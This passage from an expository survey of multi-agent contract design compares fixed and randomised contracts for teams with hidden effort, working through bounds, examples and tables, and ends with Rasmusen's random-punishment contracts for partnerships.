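- Some team S′ has the highest potential under the new shares, and it must be at least the average. No agent can gain by switching at the maximum of the potential, so S′ is a pure equilibrium. Its value f(S′) is at least its potential, and so at least (1 − 1/γ) times the original average value.

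The example with yields of 180 and 200 illustrates the lemma. In its mixed equilibrium, each agent's share is 1/36, and the principal earns 183.6 from an expected yield of 194.4. Doubling the shares to 1/18 gives a potential of 162 if one agent works and 164 if both do, so both working is a pure equilibrium. The lemma guarantees a yield of at least 97.2, and the actual yield is 200. The principal keeps 8/9 of that, or 177.8.

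Higher shares leave less for the principal. If the agents already receive 60 per cent of the value, doubling their shares would cost more than the project is worth. Dütting and colleagues therefore apply the lemma only to part of the team and treat three cases separately.

- One agent receives more than three quarters of the value and is responsible for nearly all of it. (The exact condition is that 1 − αᵢ times the expected value of i's own work is at least four times that of the others' work.) The principal hires only this agent and raises its share to halfway between αᵢ and 1. At worst this halves the principal's share and halves the value of the agent's work, and the agent was responsible for at least 16/17 of the total value. The principal keeps at least 4/17 of the original profit. Dropout stability is not enough to prove this case. The proof also uses the fact that, in the original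 equilibrium, the agent would not have gained by committing to the action it chooses at the higher share.
- One agent receives more than three quarters of the value, but the others' work matters too. The principal drops the expensive agent and doubles the other shares, which then total at most a half. By the lemma, the remaining agents produce at least half of what they did before, and the principal keeps at least half of that. What they produced before was worth at least a fifth of the original profit, so the principal keeps at least 1/20.
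- No agent receives more than three quarters. The principal splits the team into two groups, each with shares totalling at most three quarters, and keeps the more productive group. Raising its shares by a sixth brings them to at most 7/8, which leaves the principal at least 1/8. The lemma guarantees a seventh of what the group produced before, and the group produced at least half of the total. The principal keeps at least 1/2 × 1/7 × 1/8 = 1/112.

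Dütting and colleagues state the theorem without a number, but their proof gives a constant of 112.

### What the constant leaves open

Taken literally, a factor of 112 guarantees a principal little. A fixed contract could still earn less than 1 per cent of what the principal could get from secret assignments under another fixed contract. The examples with substitutes show gains of at most 3.5 per cent, so the true constant could lie anywhere between 1.035 and 112.

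It is probably much closer to the lower end. The proof discards half the team in its worst case, and the lemma gives far better results when the payments are a small part of the project's value. Suppose that the shares in the original equilibrium add up to σ, and the principal multiplies all of them by 1/√σ. The new shares total √σ, so the principal keeps 1 − √σ of the value, and the lemma guarantees at least 1 − √σ of the original value. Since the principal originally kept 1 − σ, its profit is at least

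(1 − √σ)² / (1 − σ) = (1 − √σ) / (1 + √σ)

of what it was. If the payments come to 1 per cent of the project's value, the principal keeps at least 82 per cent of its profit, and if they come to 0.01 per cent it keeps at least 98 per cent. Even this formula is cautious. The best secret assignments in the OR project at v = 348 pay out 3 per cent of the value, for which the formula guarantees 70 per cent, whereas the best pure equilibrium actually earns 97 per cent as much.

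Researchers have found much smaller constants for related problems. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for substitutes who either work or rest. The algorithm finds a contract that earns at least 1/3.287 of the best pure profit, up to an arbitrarily small error, and its proof also treats expensive and cheap agents separately. By the lifting theorem, the same contract earns at least about 1/368 of the best profit in any coarse correlated equilibrium. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (2026) bounds how much a principal can gain by controlling what the agents know, compared with telling them everything. For substitutes, the gain is at most a factor of 4/3. This bound is tight and still holds if the agents may mix. Neither result improves the 112, but both suggest that careful proofs can bring such constants down to single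 figures.

A small constant would not mean that fixed contracts are good in absolute terms. In AND projects, randomising under fixed payments gains nothing, yet Babaioff and colleagues note that the ratio between the first best and the best pure profit has no upper limit. So even where a fixed contract does as well as mixing, the principal may still be losing most of the possible profit to hidden effort.

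### Projects where the gap is large

The table gives the largest possible ratio between the best profit in a coarse correlated equilibrium and the best profit in a pure one. All payments are fixed.

| How efforts combine | Agents work or rest | Agents have several actions |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, or XOS more generally | at most a constant | at most a constant |
| Subadditive | grows as √n | grows as √n |
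| Complements | 1 (no gap) | no limit (but 1 for correlated equilibria) |
| No restriction | no limit, even with four agents | no limit |

Dütting and colleagues proved most of these results. For subadditive projects they showed that the ratio can grow at least as fast as √n and no faster than n, and Ezra and colleagues have since proved that √n is the right rate. (If the payments may vary with the assignments, the gain can be unlimited even for complements, as Dütting and colleagues acknowledge.)

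The four-agent project shows how fixed payments can leave a large relative gap. Agents 1 and 2 each have an effort cost of 1, and agents 3 and 4 have none. Agents 1 and 2 together produce 2. With the help of agent 3, agent 4 or both, they produce 1 + φ ≈ 2.618, where φ is the golden ratio. Agents 1 and 3 alone produce 1, as do agents 2 and 4. Any other team produces as much as the best of these teams within it, or nothing if it contains none of them.

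| Who works | Value | Share for agent 1 | Share for agent 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 2.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 |
| All four | 2.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | −0.618 |

When agent 3 helps, agent 1 needs only a small share, because the team would produce nothing without it. Agent 2 needs a large share, because agents 1 and 3 would still produce 1 without it. When agent 4 helps instead, agent 1 needs the large share and agent 2 the small one. The golden ratio makes the two shares add up to exactly 1 in both cases. The remaining teams are no better, so no pure equilibrium earns the principal anything.

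Suppose that agents 1 and 2 always work, while agents 3 and 4 each help with probability 0.191, independently. Agents 1 and 2 do not know who is helping, so each decides whether to work based on its average contribution, which is 2.02. A share of 0.494 is enough to get each of them to work, and the principal earns about 0.025.

Secret assignments improve on this. If the principal tosses a coin to choose which of agents 3 and 4 will help, and keeps the choice secret, agents 1 and 2 each add (2.618 + 1.618) / 2 = 2.118 on average. Each needs a share of 0.472, and the principal earns 0.146. The gain comes from the payment formula, which divides the cost of effort by the average contribution. Suppose an agent adds 1 half of the time and 2 the other half, and its effort costs 1. If it knows which case applies, it needs a share of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.75. If it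 does not know, it needs only 1/1.5 = 0.67.

The ratio is unlimited here because the best pure profit is zero. The absolute gains are modest. The first best is 0.618, and the principal gets about a quarter of that with the coin and 4 per cent with the mixed equilibrium. The example also depends on exact numbers, but its basic feature is plausible in practice, because in many teams the choice of helper determines whose work is indispensable.

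The subadditive example uses the same method on a larger scale. It has 2n workers, each with an effort cost of 2/(3n), and two helpers whose effort is free. If all the workers work, half of them add 1 each and the other half add 2 each. Which half adds more depends on whether exactly one helper is working. If the workers know what the helpers are doing, their shares add up to 1 and the principal keeps nothing. If each helper works with probability one half, every worker adds 1.5 on average, the shares add up to 8/9, and the principal keeps a ninth of a value that grows roughly as 2√n. The principal earns at most 6.5 in any pure equilibrium, however large the team is.

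In this example, the gap grows slowly as the team of AI subsystems gets larger. The principal can always earn 5 by having only the two helpers work, and the mix does not beat that until there are about 775 workers. With 10,000 workers, the principal earns 16.4 from the mix, a little over three times as much.

Ezra and colleagues proved that the gap cannot grow faster than √n by constructing contracts that come close enough to the best coarse correlated equilibrium. Each contract pays either a single agent or a group of about √n agents who all receive the same small share. Their proof therefore also limits what a principal can lose by paying its agents equally. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that pay all hired agents the same amount, because many workplaces limit differences in pay for fairness. For subadditive projects, the worst-case loss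 from equal pay also grows as √n. Ezra and colleagues bound both this loss and the gap between equilibria by 8,000√n. For teams of fewer than about 20,000 agents, the earlier proof by Dütting and colleagues gives a smaller bound on the gap between equilibria, 56n, so the new result matters mainly for the theory.

For complements with several actions, the gap appears only in coarse correlated equilibria. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the first agent has a cheap action and an expensive one, the second agent has one action, and the project is worth its cost only if they take all three. A pure equilibrium would require shares that add up to 1. The principal instead tells both agents to take all their actions 80 per cent of the time and none the rest of the time, and earns 0.156. An agent that must commit in advance cannot do better than follow these instructions. But once the first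 agent sees that it has been told to work, it would gain 0.175 by taking only the cheap action and nothing by following the instruction. An agent that reads its assignment before acting would therefore disobey, so the principal cannot rely on this gap if its agents can reconsider.

### Agents that learn by trial

The lifting theorem shows that a good pure equilibrium exists, but agents who learn by trial and error may not reach it. Suppose they repeat the same task many times. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by taking its best single action in every round, with the others' actions unchanged. Many learning methods bring average regret per round towards zero.

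If every agent learns in this way, their joint behaviour over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents' actions in a randomly chosen round can be treated as a draw of assignments. An agent with no regret would not have gained by replacing all its choices with one fixed action, which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This holds even if the agents keep changing what they do. A contract that does well in every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore does well with all such learners.

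When substitutes either work or rest and all effort has a cost, such a contract is easy to find. The principal pays each member of S, the team in the best pure equilibrium, slightly more than c / Δᵢ on success and pays everyone else nothing. Each member's work adds least when all the other members work, so a payment that makes working worthwhile then does so whatever the others do. In every coarse correlated equilibrium, S therefore works every time and the principal earns almost exactly the best pure profit. In the OR project at v = 348, a payment just above 13.55 to each member is enough.

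Agents with several actions are harder to control, because one contract can have good and bad equilibria. For substitutes, Dütting and colleagues proved that the principal can adjust any fixed contract so that every coarse correlated equilibrium earns at least a constant fraction of the original contract's profit in a given pure equilibrium. The principal multiplies each share by γ and adds a tiny amount, which gives agents whose effort is free a reason to exert it. The proof compares the value f(S) in the original equilibrium with the average value F in any coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract.

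- No agent would gain by going back to its action in the original equilibrium. Dütting and colleagues add up these conditions over all the agents, after dividing each by the agent's share.
- Because the agents are substitutes, what they contribute now adds up to at most F. If each considered going back while the others carried on, their extra contributions would add up to at least f(S) − F.
- The higher shares make the original effort cheaper relative to pay, so its cost offsets at most f(S)/γ of those extra contributions.
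- Going back is not worthwhile, so f(S) − F − f(S)/γ is at most F. Hence F is at least ½ · (1 − 1/γ) · f(S).

Doubling the shares therefore guarantees at least a quarter of the original value. A case analysis like the earlier one then shows that the principal can afford the higher shares and keeps at least 1/224 of the original profit. Combined with the lifting theorem, this means that some fixed contract earns, in every coarse correlated equilibrium, at least 1/25,088 of the most that any fixed contract could earn in its best such equilibrium. A direct proof would probably give a much larger fraction, because the main step of the robustness argument can start from any dropout-stable behaviour, not just a pure equilibrium.

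The guarantee does not extend to XOS projects. Dütting and colleagues point out that in some of them, every contract has a pure equilibrium that earns far less than the best equilibrium under the best contract. Projects with complements can have the same problem. In the AND project, for example, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to rest at the payment of 1.34.

There is some evidence that language models can learn in the way the theorem requires. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested models in repeated decisions and games, and found that in a large portion of cases their total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret shrank. But the models had full feedback, meaning that after each round they could see what every action would have earned. An agent in a team with hidden effort usually learns only whether the project succeeded and what it was paid,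 and cannot tell whether the project would have succeeded without its work.

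## The case for payments tied to secret assignments

In the schemes considered so far, an agent's payment for success does not depend on the assignments the principal draws. But the principal still knows the assignments when the result comes in, and can use them to decide whom to pay. In the OR project with v = 348, this raises profit from 318.3 to almost 342.7, compared with a first best of 343.2. It also recovers almost all of the first best in some projects that no fixed contract can make profitable.

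### Private recommendations

The idea goes back to Roger Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). In Myerson's model, each agent may know something the principal does not, and each takes an action the principal cannot control. The principal can question the agents, instruct them and commit to an action of its own, such as a payment rule. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) describes Myerson's main result, which is that the principal can do as well with a simple procedure as with any more elaborate exchange of messages. In this procedure, each agent secretly reports what it knows, the principal privately recommends an action to each, and honesty and obedience form an equilibrium. Economists call this result the revelation principle.

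When only effort is hidden in a team, the agents have nothing to report, so the procedure consists only of private recommendations and payments. If the payments are fixed, it produces a correlated equilibrium, as Myerson noted. But Myerson's principal may also choose the payments and recommendations together. Strausz (2012), in *Mediated contracts and mechanism design*, argues that economists had overlooked how much this joint choice matters for the best contract when effort is hidden. He also shows that Myerson's framework is equivalent to the mediated contracts that Rahman and Obara had proposed for partnerships.

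### How a randomised contract works

*Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions* (Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed and randomised contracts for teams in which each agent may have any number of actions and the project any number of results.

1. The principal commits to a probability for every plan, where a plan assigns an action to each agent. It also commits to what each agent will receive for every combination of plan and result.
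2. It draws a plan and privately tells each agent that agent's own part.
3. Each agent chooses an action, and may disobey.
4. The result depends on what the agents actually did, and on luck.
5. The principal pays according to the result and the plan it drew.

The payments depend on what the principal told the agents to do, because nobody sees what they did. An agent knows its own instruction but not the others', so when it acts it does not know how much it will be paid for a success.

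For agents who either work or rest, the condition for obedience resembles the earlier payment formula. Take an agent i and a set T of other agents. Let m(T) be the probability of the plan in which i and the members of T work and everyone else rests, and let b(T) be what i receives if that plan succeeds. Agent i obeys an instruction to work if

Σ m(T) · b(T) · [f(T∪i) − f(T)] ≥ c · Σ m(T),

where both sums run over every possible T. The left side is what i's work adds to its expected pay, and the right side is what the work costs. If b(T) is the same for every T, this is the old formula with i's average marginal contribution. An agent with an instruction to rest receives nothing whatever happens, so it has no reason to work. When agents have more than two actions, there is one such obedience constraint for each recommended action and each alternative to it.

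### A project that no fixed contract makes profitable

Cacciamani and colleagues give an example with two agents. The project is worth 1 if it succeeds. It is certain to succeed if both agents work, succeeds with probability 0.4 if one works, and never succeeds if neither does. Work costs each agent 0.4. A principal who could see effort would have both agents work, for a profit of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

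With a fixed contract, the principal earns nothing. To get one agent to work, it must promise that agent 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 on success, which is all the project is worth. To get both to work, it must promise each of them 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, a total of 1.33. The agents are complements, since an agent adds 0.6 when the other works and 0.4 when the other rests, so by the theorems on complements, neither mixing nor secret assignments under fixed payments can help.

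Suppose the principal draws one of three plans with equal probability. If the project succeeds and only one agent was told to work, the principal pays that agent 2. Otherwise it pays nothing.

| Plan | Probability | Chance of success | Expected payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only A works | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Only B works | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

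An agent told to work thinks it is equally likely to be working alone or with the other. If it works, its expected pay is ½ × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which just covers its cost. If it rests, it gets nothing, because a lone worker who rests never produces a success. So it is willing to work, and the principal's average profit is (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) / 3 = 1/15. The best fixed contract earns zero, so the ratio of the two profits is infinite.

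All the profit comes from the plan in which both agents work for no pay. They would not do so if they knew which plan the principal had drawn. The principal loses money on the other two plans, but includes them to create cases in which a success proves who worked.

In a team, the principal can't simply replace the gamble between 2 and 0 with a certain 1, even if the agents are risk-neutral, because the size of the payment is tied to what the others are doing, and so to how much the agent's work matters. The replacement would work with a single agent, whose chance of success depends only on its own action. If the principal in the example promises a certain 1 to every agent it tells to work, an obedient agent's expected pay rises from 0.4 to 0.7. But resting now pays 0.2, since the agent is sometimes rewarded for the other's work, and the principal loses a third on average.

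Random payments help only when one agent's effort affects how informative the result is about another's effort. Having several agents is not enough. In *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026), a principal assigns agents to separate projects and observes each agent's own success or failure. Random payments add nothing there, because replacing each one with its average changes neither the profit nor any agent's incentive.

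### Rare assignments and large bonuses

Nothing in the example requires the three plans to be equally likely. Suppose that each agent works alone with probability e, and that both work the rest of the time. An agent then has an instruction to work with probability 1 − e, but earns a bonus only when it works alone. To cover its costs, the bonus b must satisfy

e × 0.4 × b = 0.4 × (1 − e), so b = (1 − e) / e.

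The principal's expected profit is then

(1 − 2e) × 1 + 2e × 0.4 − 0.8 × (1 − e) = 1/5 − 2e/5.

| Probability of each lone assignment | Bonus | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.160 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.196 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.1996 |

Profit approaches the first best of 0.2 as e shrinks, while the bonus grows without limit. But the principal cannot set e to zero, because without lone assignments it could never pay the bonus. Each agent would then need 0.67, and profit would drop from just under 0.2 to −0.33. There is no best contract, because the principal can always earn more by making the bonus rarer and larger.

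Cacciamani and colleagues prove this point with another example, in which one agent in effect inspects the other. Agent 2's work costs it 0.25. Agent 1 has two free actions. The first lets the project go ahead, and it then succeeds for certain if agent 2 worked and half the time if not. The second ruins the project but produces a result that shows whether agent 2 worked. Success is worth 1 to the principal, who can earn at most 0.5 with a fixed contract. A randomised contract secretly tells agent 1 to ruin the project with probability ε, and pays 1/(4ε) to agent 2 if the result shows that it worked. Agent 2 then works every time, and the principal earns 0.75 − ε. The principal cannot earn the full 0.75, because the project would then have to go ahead every time, and there would be no inspections on which to base agent 2's pay.

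The infinite gap depends on a principal that can sometimes pay out more than the project brings in, for instance by pooling the earnings of many projects. In the two-agent example a success is worth 1, and even the mildest version of the scheme pays 2. If no payment may exceed the value of a success, the advantage disappears, because an agent working alone then gains at most 0.4 × 1 from working. That only covers the cost of working on that occasion and leaves nothing towards the cost of working when both agents do.

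### The least that effort can cost

When each agent either works or rests and the project either succeeds or fails, we can calculate a general rule from the obedience constraint, though it is not one of the paper's theorems. Suppose the principal wants agent i to work nearly all the time. Let T be the set of other agents who work, and let L(T) = f(T) / f(T∪i) be the chance of success without i's work divided by the chance with it.

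- Let w(T) be the expected pay that agent i, having an instruction to work, gets from the plan in which the others working are T.
- If i rests instead, success is less likely by the factor L(T), so that plan pays i only L(T) · w(T).
- By working, i therefore gains (1 − L(T)) · w(T) from each plan. It obeys if these gains add up to at least c.
- Each unit of expected pay buys 1 − L(T) units of incentive, which is most where L(T) is lowest. The principal should load all of i's pay onto that plan.

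The least expected pay for an instruction to work is therefore

c / (1 − L), where L is the lowest value of L(T).

The principal can make the plan with the lowest ratio as rare as it likes, provided the bonus is large enough. Payments after a failure don't help, because an agent makes failure more likely by resting.

The rule gives the right answer for the two-agent example. The ratio is 0.4 / 1 = 0.4 when the other agent works and 0 / 0.4 = 0 when it rests. The lowest ratio, L, is therefore 0, so the least expected pay is 0.4. This equals the cost of the effort, which is why profit approaches the first best. The fixed contract for two workers can use only the ratio of 0.4, so it has to pay 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The rule also fits the example with the inspector if we take the lowest ratio over results as well as plans. One result occurs only if agent 2 worked, so L is zero and agent 2 costs the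 principal 0.25.

In an AND project, the ratio L(T) doesn't depend on what the other agents do. With the usual subtasks, agent i's own subtask succeeds with probability 0.91 with effort and 0.09 without. The whole project's chance of success is that probability multiplied by the others' chances, which cancel in the ratio, so L(T) is always 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.099. A fixed contract already achieves the least expected pay, 1.11, so the principal gains nothing by randomising the payments.

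The agents are complements in both this AND project and the example with the infinite gap, so whether agents are complements or substitutes does not determine whether random payments help. That distinction is about how many percentage points an agent adds to the chance of success, while the value of a random payment depends on the factor by which the agent multiplies that chance. In the infinite-gap example, an agent adds 60 points when the other works and 40 when it works alone, but it multiplies the chance by only 2.5 in the first case and raises it from zero in the second. Random payments are useless when the factor is always largest with the whole team working, which is a stronger condition than being complements.

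With substitutes, the factor is always largest when everyone else rests. As more of the others work, the chance of success without agent i rises and i's contribution falls, and both changes push L(T) towards 1. The best time to pay a substitute is therefore when it works alone. The rule then gives c · f({i}) / (f({i}) − f(∅)), where ∅ is the empty team, which equals the agent's expected pay under a fixed contract that hires it alone. Under fixed contracts, hiring a second worker raises the first worker's pay, but with payments tied to secret assignments, the principal can have the whole team at work and pay each member little more than it would pay that member as the only worker.

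### The OR project again

In the OR project the ratio is 0.918 / 0.992 = 0.926 if the other agent works and 0.172 / 0.918 = 0.187 if it rests. The corresponding expected payments are 13.44 and 1.23. With v = 348 and both agents at work almost every time, profit approaches

348 × 0.9919 − 2 × 1.23 = 342.7.

The next table shows the results of the rule for several values of e, the probability of each of the two assignments in which only one worker is told to work. As before, the principal pays only a lone worker, and only on success.

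| e | Bonus | Chance of success | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.68 | 0.943 | 326.4 |
| 0.1 | 12.06 | 0.977 | 337.8 |
| 0.01 | 132.7 | 0.990 | 342.2 |
| 0.001 | 1,339 | 0.992 | 342.7 |

The best fixed contract yields a profit of 318.3, the best mixed equilibrium 324.3, and the best secret assignments under fixed payments 327.4. Under those secret assignments, each agent works alone about 15 per cent of the time. If the principal keeps the assignments but pays only agents who work alone, a bonus of 7.59 is enough, the expected wage bill falls from 10.1 to 2.1, and profit rises to 335.4. Making the lone assignments rarer can add up to 7.3 more, so the changes to payments and assignments each account for about half of the improvement over 327.4.

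The principal can get most of the gain without enormous bonuses. At e = 0.1, the bonus of 12.06 is smaller than the 13.55 that a fixed contract promises to both agents on every success, and the principal pays it in only about 18 per cent of projects. Even so, profit is 337.8, which is four fifths of the way from the best fixed contract's profit to the limit. If the principal never pays more than the 348 that a success is worth, it can still earn 342.5. The problem in the infinite-gap example hardly matters here, because the cost of effort is small relative to v.

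The scheme is also more reliable than mixing. With e = 0.01, the project succeeds with probability 0.990, compared with 0.976 under the best mix and 0.992 when both agents always work. The principal's extra profit comes almost entirely from the agents' surplus. Each agent's surplus over the cost of effort is 12.44 under the fixed contract for two workers and about 0.23 under the randomised one.

An agent in this scheme can decide whether to work without predicting whether the other will obey an instruction to work. It earns a bonus only when the other has been told to rest, and an agent told to rest has no reason to disobey. If the principal raises the bonus slightly above the figure in the table, obedience becomes the only equilibrium. The instructions must still stay secret, because two agents who learned that both had been told to work would know that neither could earn a bonus.

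Rare bonuses are also a problem for agents that learn from experience instead of calculating their expected pay. Suppose an agent instructed to work tries both working and resting many times and compares the average pay. The true difference is 1, the cost of effort, but pay is very noisy when e = 0.01 because even an obedient agent gets a bonus less than once in a hundred tries. The agent would need about 770 trials of each action for the difference to reach two standard errors. At e = 0.1 it needs about 64, and under the fixed contract that keeps both agents working it needs about 61. A principal with such agents would do better to choose a moderate e than to lower it further for the last five units of profit.

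### Larger teams

In larger teams the principal can choose among revealing plans. In a majority vote among three agents with v = 144, the best fixed contract earns 118.9 and mixing earns 121.9. The ratio L(T) is 0.863 when both of the others work, 0.186 when one does and 0.145 when neither does. Taken literally, the rule favours assigning one agent to work alone, and profit then approaches 137.2, against a first best of 137.7. But a lone worker succeeds only 16 per cent of the time, so each such assignment wastes most of the project's value and needs a very large bonus.

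Assigning two agents to work is nearly as revealing as assigning one, and much cheaper. Suppose that each of the three possible pairs works with probability 0.01 and that all three agents work otherwise. If the principal pays only the members of a pair, the bonus is about 72 and profit is 136.5. With lone assignments at the same probabilities, the bonus is about 730 and profit is 133.7. The lowest ratio determines the limit, but a principal that cares about the size of the bonus may prefer a plan with a slightly higher ratio.

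The gain can be much larger than in these examples. Suppose that ten agents each add 0.1 to the probability of success, whatever the others do, that a success is worth 10 and that effort costs each agent 0.6. Each agent's work is worth 1 to the principal, so the first best is 10 − 6 = 4. A fixed contract has to promise each worker 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 for a success. The principal earns 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4 with one worker, but would lose money with two because it would have to promise 12 for a success worth 10. Mixing and secret assignments do not reduce the payment each worker needs, because an agent's marginal contribution is always 0.1. But if only one agent is assigned to work, a success proves that the agent worked, so L is zero. Payments tied to lone assignments can therefore bring the profit as close as the principal likes to 4, which is ten times the profit of the best fixed contract.

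This example is an extreme case of a general limit. Suppose the project cannot succeed if everyone rests and is subadditive, as all projects with substitutes are. No contract can earn more than the first best, which is v · f(S) minus the costs of some team S. Because the project is subadditive, the first best is at most the sum of v · f({i}) − cᵢ over the members of S. Each term is what the principal would earn by hiring agent i alone under a fixed contract. With n agents, a randomised contract can therefore earn at most n times as much as the best fixed one. Dütting and colleagues cite a more general version for agents with several actions, in which the limit is the total number of actions. The limit does not apply to the infinite-gap project, because two workers succeed more than twice as often as one.

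The theorem that randomising gains at most a constant factor for substitutes still holds, but only for fixed payments. The whole tenfold gain for the ten agents comes from dropping that restriction.

### When a fixed contract is good enough

Cacciamani and colleagues note that randomised contracts are complex to implement and require agents to be highly rational, and that some agents may refuse to take part. For these reasons, they also study how well a simple fixed contract can do, and find that the answer depends on how costly effort is.

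Suppose the principal gives each of n agents a share 1 / (n(1 + δ)) of the project's value and keeps the remaining δ / (1 + δ), where δ is any positive number. The effort plan that maximises one agent's share of the expected value minus everyone's total effort cost is an equilibrium. If one agent departs from this plan, that difference changes by exactly as much as the agent's own payoff, so no agent can gain by departing. The plan guarantees the principal at least δ / (1 + δ) of what the first best would be if all effort cost n(1 + δ) times as much.

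In the OR project with v = 348, the best δ is about 8.3, which gives a guarantee of 275, or 80 per cent of the first best. The contract actually yields 308, since it pays each agent 18.7 on success and both work. In the example with the infinite gap, effort by both agents costs 80 per cent of the project's value, and the guarantee is zero for every δ.

An overseer therefore gains relatively less from randomising when a success is worth far more than the effort. As v grows, the saving in the OR project levels off at about 24.4, the difference between paying two agents 13.44 each and paying them 1.23 each. That saving is more than nine tenths of the wage bill but a shrinking fraction of the profit.

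### Finding a good randomised contract

The principal must choose the probability of each plan and the payments attached to it. Expected payments are products of the two, so both the profit and the obedience constraints contain products of unknowns. This makes the problem quadratic and apparently hard to solve. Cacciamani and colleagues turn it into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

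- For each plan, agent and result, they replace the product of the plan's probability and the payment with a single unknown x. Everything in the problem is then linear.
- This creates a loophole. The program could give a plan zero probability but a positive x, which would mean an infinite bonus on an occasion that never arises. It would then report the unreachable limit, such as 0.2 in the two-agent example.
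- To close the loophole, they require x to be at most M times the plan's probability, for some large number M. This is the same as capping every payment at M.
- After solving the program, they divide each x by the probability of its plan to recover the actual payment.

The paper proves that the principal's loss from the cap can be made as small as desired by choosing a large enough M, and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy. In the worst case, M has to be astronomically large. A principal with a limited budget can instead set M to the largest payment it can afford, and the program then finds the best contract within that budget.

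The main obstacle is the size of the problem. The input must list the chance of each result for every plan, and n agents who either work or rest have 2ⁿ plans. The program must also choose a payment for each agent, plan and result. With two possible results, two agents have 4 plans and 16 payments, ten have 1,024 plans and 20,480 payments, and twenty have about a million plans and 42 million payments. With three effort levels instead of two, ten agents have 59,049 plans. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore regard small teams as the most interesting application of their results.

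The problem is easier for some large teams. If the agents are identical, only the number at work matters, so a team of twenty has 21 kinds of plan. If the agents are substitutes who either work or rest, the principal can skip the program, provided it can pay large bonuses. It instead gives each agent a price that depends only on f(∅) and f({i}), not on who else is in the team, and looks for the team S that maximises v · f(S) minus the sum of its members' prices. Feldman calls this a demand query. For a narrower class called gross substitutes, the principal can answer it by adding agents one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most value net of its price, and stopping when no remaining agent is worth its price.

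When each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, as in the team of ten, even that procedure is unnecessary. If the project cannot succeed without effort, the principal hires every agent whose contribution is worth more than its effort costs. Finding the best fixed contract for such a team is NP-hard, because each agent's promised payment reduces what the principal keeps from every success the other agents help produce.

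## Teams that must divide a fixed sum: random punishment and secret roles

A partnership divides exactly what it produces, so it cannot pay a bonus larger than the project's earnings and recover the cost from other projects, as the principal in the last section could. By Holmström's theorem, it also cannot make fully efficient effort an equilibrium if its members can choose any amount of effort and care only about expected money. The partnership can use chance to partly make up for having no principal. It can punish randomly chosen members, occasionally have one member rest, or secretly give one member the principal's role.

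### Punishment by lot

Rasmusen keeps Holmström's model, in which output depends only on effort, but makes the members risk-averse. If output reaches the efficient level, the members share it. If it falls short, a "scapegoat" contract fines one randomly chosen member and divides the output and the fine among the others. A "massacre" contract instead fines everyone except one randomly chosen member, who receives the whole output and all the fines. Under both contracts, the payments add up to the output.

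Let X be the output if all n members work, x the output if one of them shirks, and w the most that a member can lose. Let u(s) be the value a member places on receiving s, and c the cost of effort on the same scale. If the others work, a member will work too under the scapegoat contract when

u(X/n) − c ≥ (1/n) · u(−w) + ((n − 1)/n) · u((x + w)/(n − 1)),

and under the massacre contract when

u(X/n) − c ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · u(−w) + (1/n) · u(x + (n − 1)w).

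(These are the conditions for members who either work or shirk completely. Rasmusen allows any amount of effort, so the right-hand side also subtracts the cost of whatever lower effort tempts the member most.)

Both right-hand sides describe a lottery that pays x/n on average, which is what the shirker would get if the team split the reduced output equally. A risk-neutral member is indifferent between the two, so the lottery deters shirking no better than the equal split. A risk-averse member likes the lottery less, so it punishes shirking more than the equal split does, without requiring any money to leave the team.

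Suppose each of three members adds 100 to the output by working, and that u(s) = 1 − 2^(−s/100), so that each extra 100 is worth half as much as the last. Effort costs 0.3. If all three work, each receives 100, which is worth 0.5, or 0.2 after the cost of effort. The table shows what a member gets by shirking while the others work, if the fine is 50.

| Rule when output is only 200 | What each member receives | Average | Value to the shirker |
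|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.7 for certain | 66.7 | 0.37 |
| Scapegoat | −50 with probability 1/3, otherwise 125 | 66.7 | 0.25 |
| Massacre | −50 with probability 2/3, otherwise 300 | 66.7 | 0.02 |

Only the massacre contract brings the value of shirking below 0.2. The scapegoat contract also works if the fine is at least 69, but a fine of 13 is enough for the massacre contract. Rasmusen proved more generally that if any contract that pays out exactly the output can make identical members work efficiently, the massacre contract can. It puts as much probability as possible on the worst payment, which makes it the riskiest lottery with a given average. Even the scapegoat contract works if the members can lose enough or are risk-averse enough.

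Both contracts can also support an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. In the example, if two members rest, the massacre lottery takes place whatever the third does. The third gets −0.33 by working and −0.11 by resting. Under an equal split, members of a team that did nothing would get zero instead of a loss.

### Is a lottery over punishments fair or credible?

If either contract works, nobody shirks and nobody is fined. But when one of three members does shirk, two thirds of the fines fall on innocent people. Rasmusen concedes that this may be "morally distressing" but compares it to a tournament, where luck also helps decide who loses and most people accept the result. If the team has even a poor measure of individual effort, it can use that measure to make the shirker somewhat more likely to be fined.

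That last reply holds only if output doesn't depend on luck. If a team can fall short by accident, the contract will sometimes fine people even when everyone has worked. Rasmusen suspects that the massacre would lose its advantage in such a team, because its accidental punishments are harsher. They are harsher for a given fine, but the team could lower the fine. In the example, a massacre with a fine of 13 and a scapegoat contract with a fine of 69 are equally unpleasant, and an accident that cut output to 200 would leave each member worse off by 0.3 under either, compared with 0.13 under an equal split.

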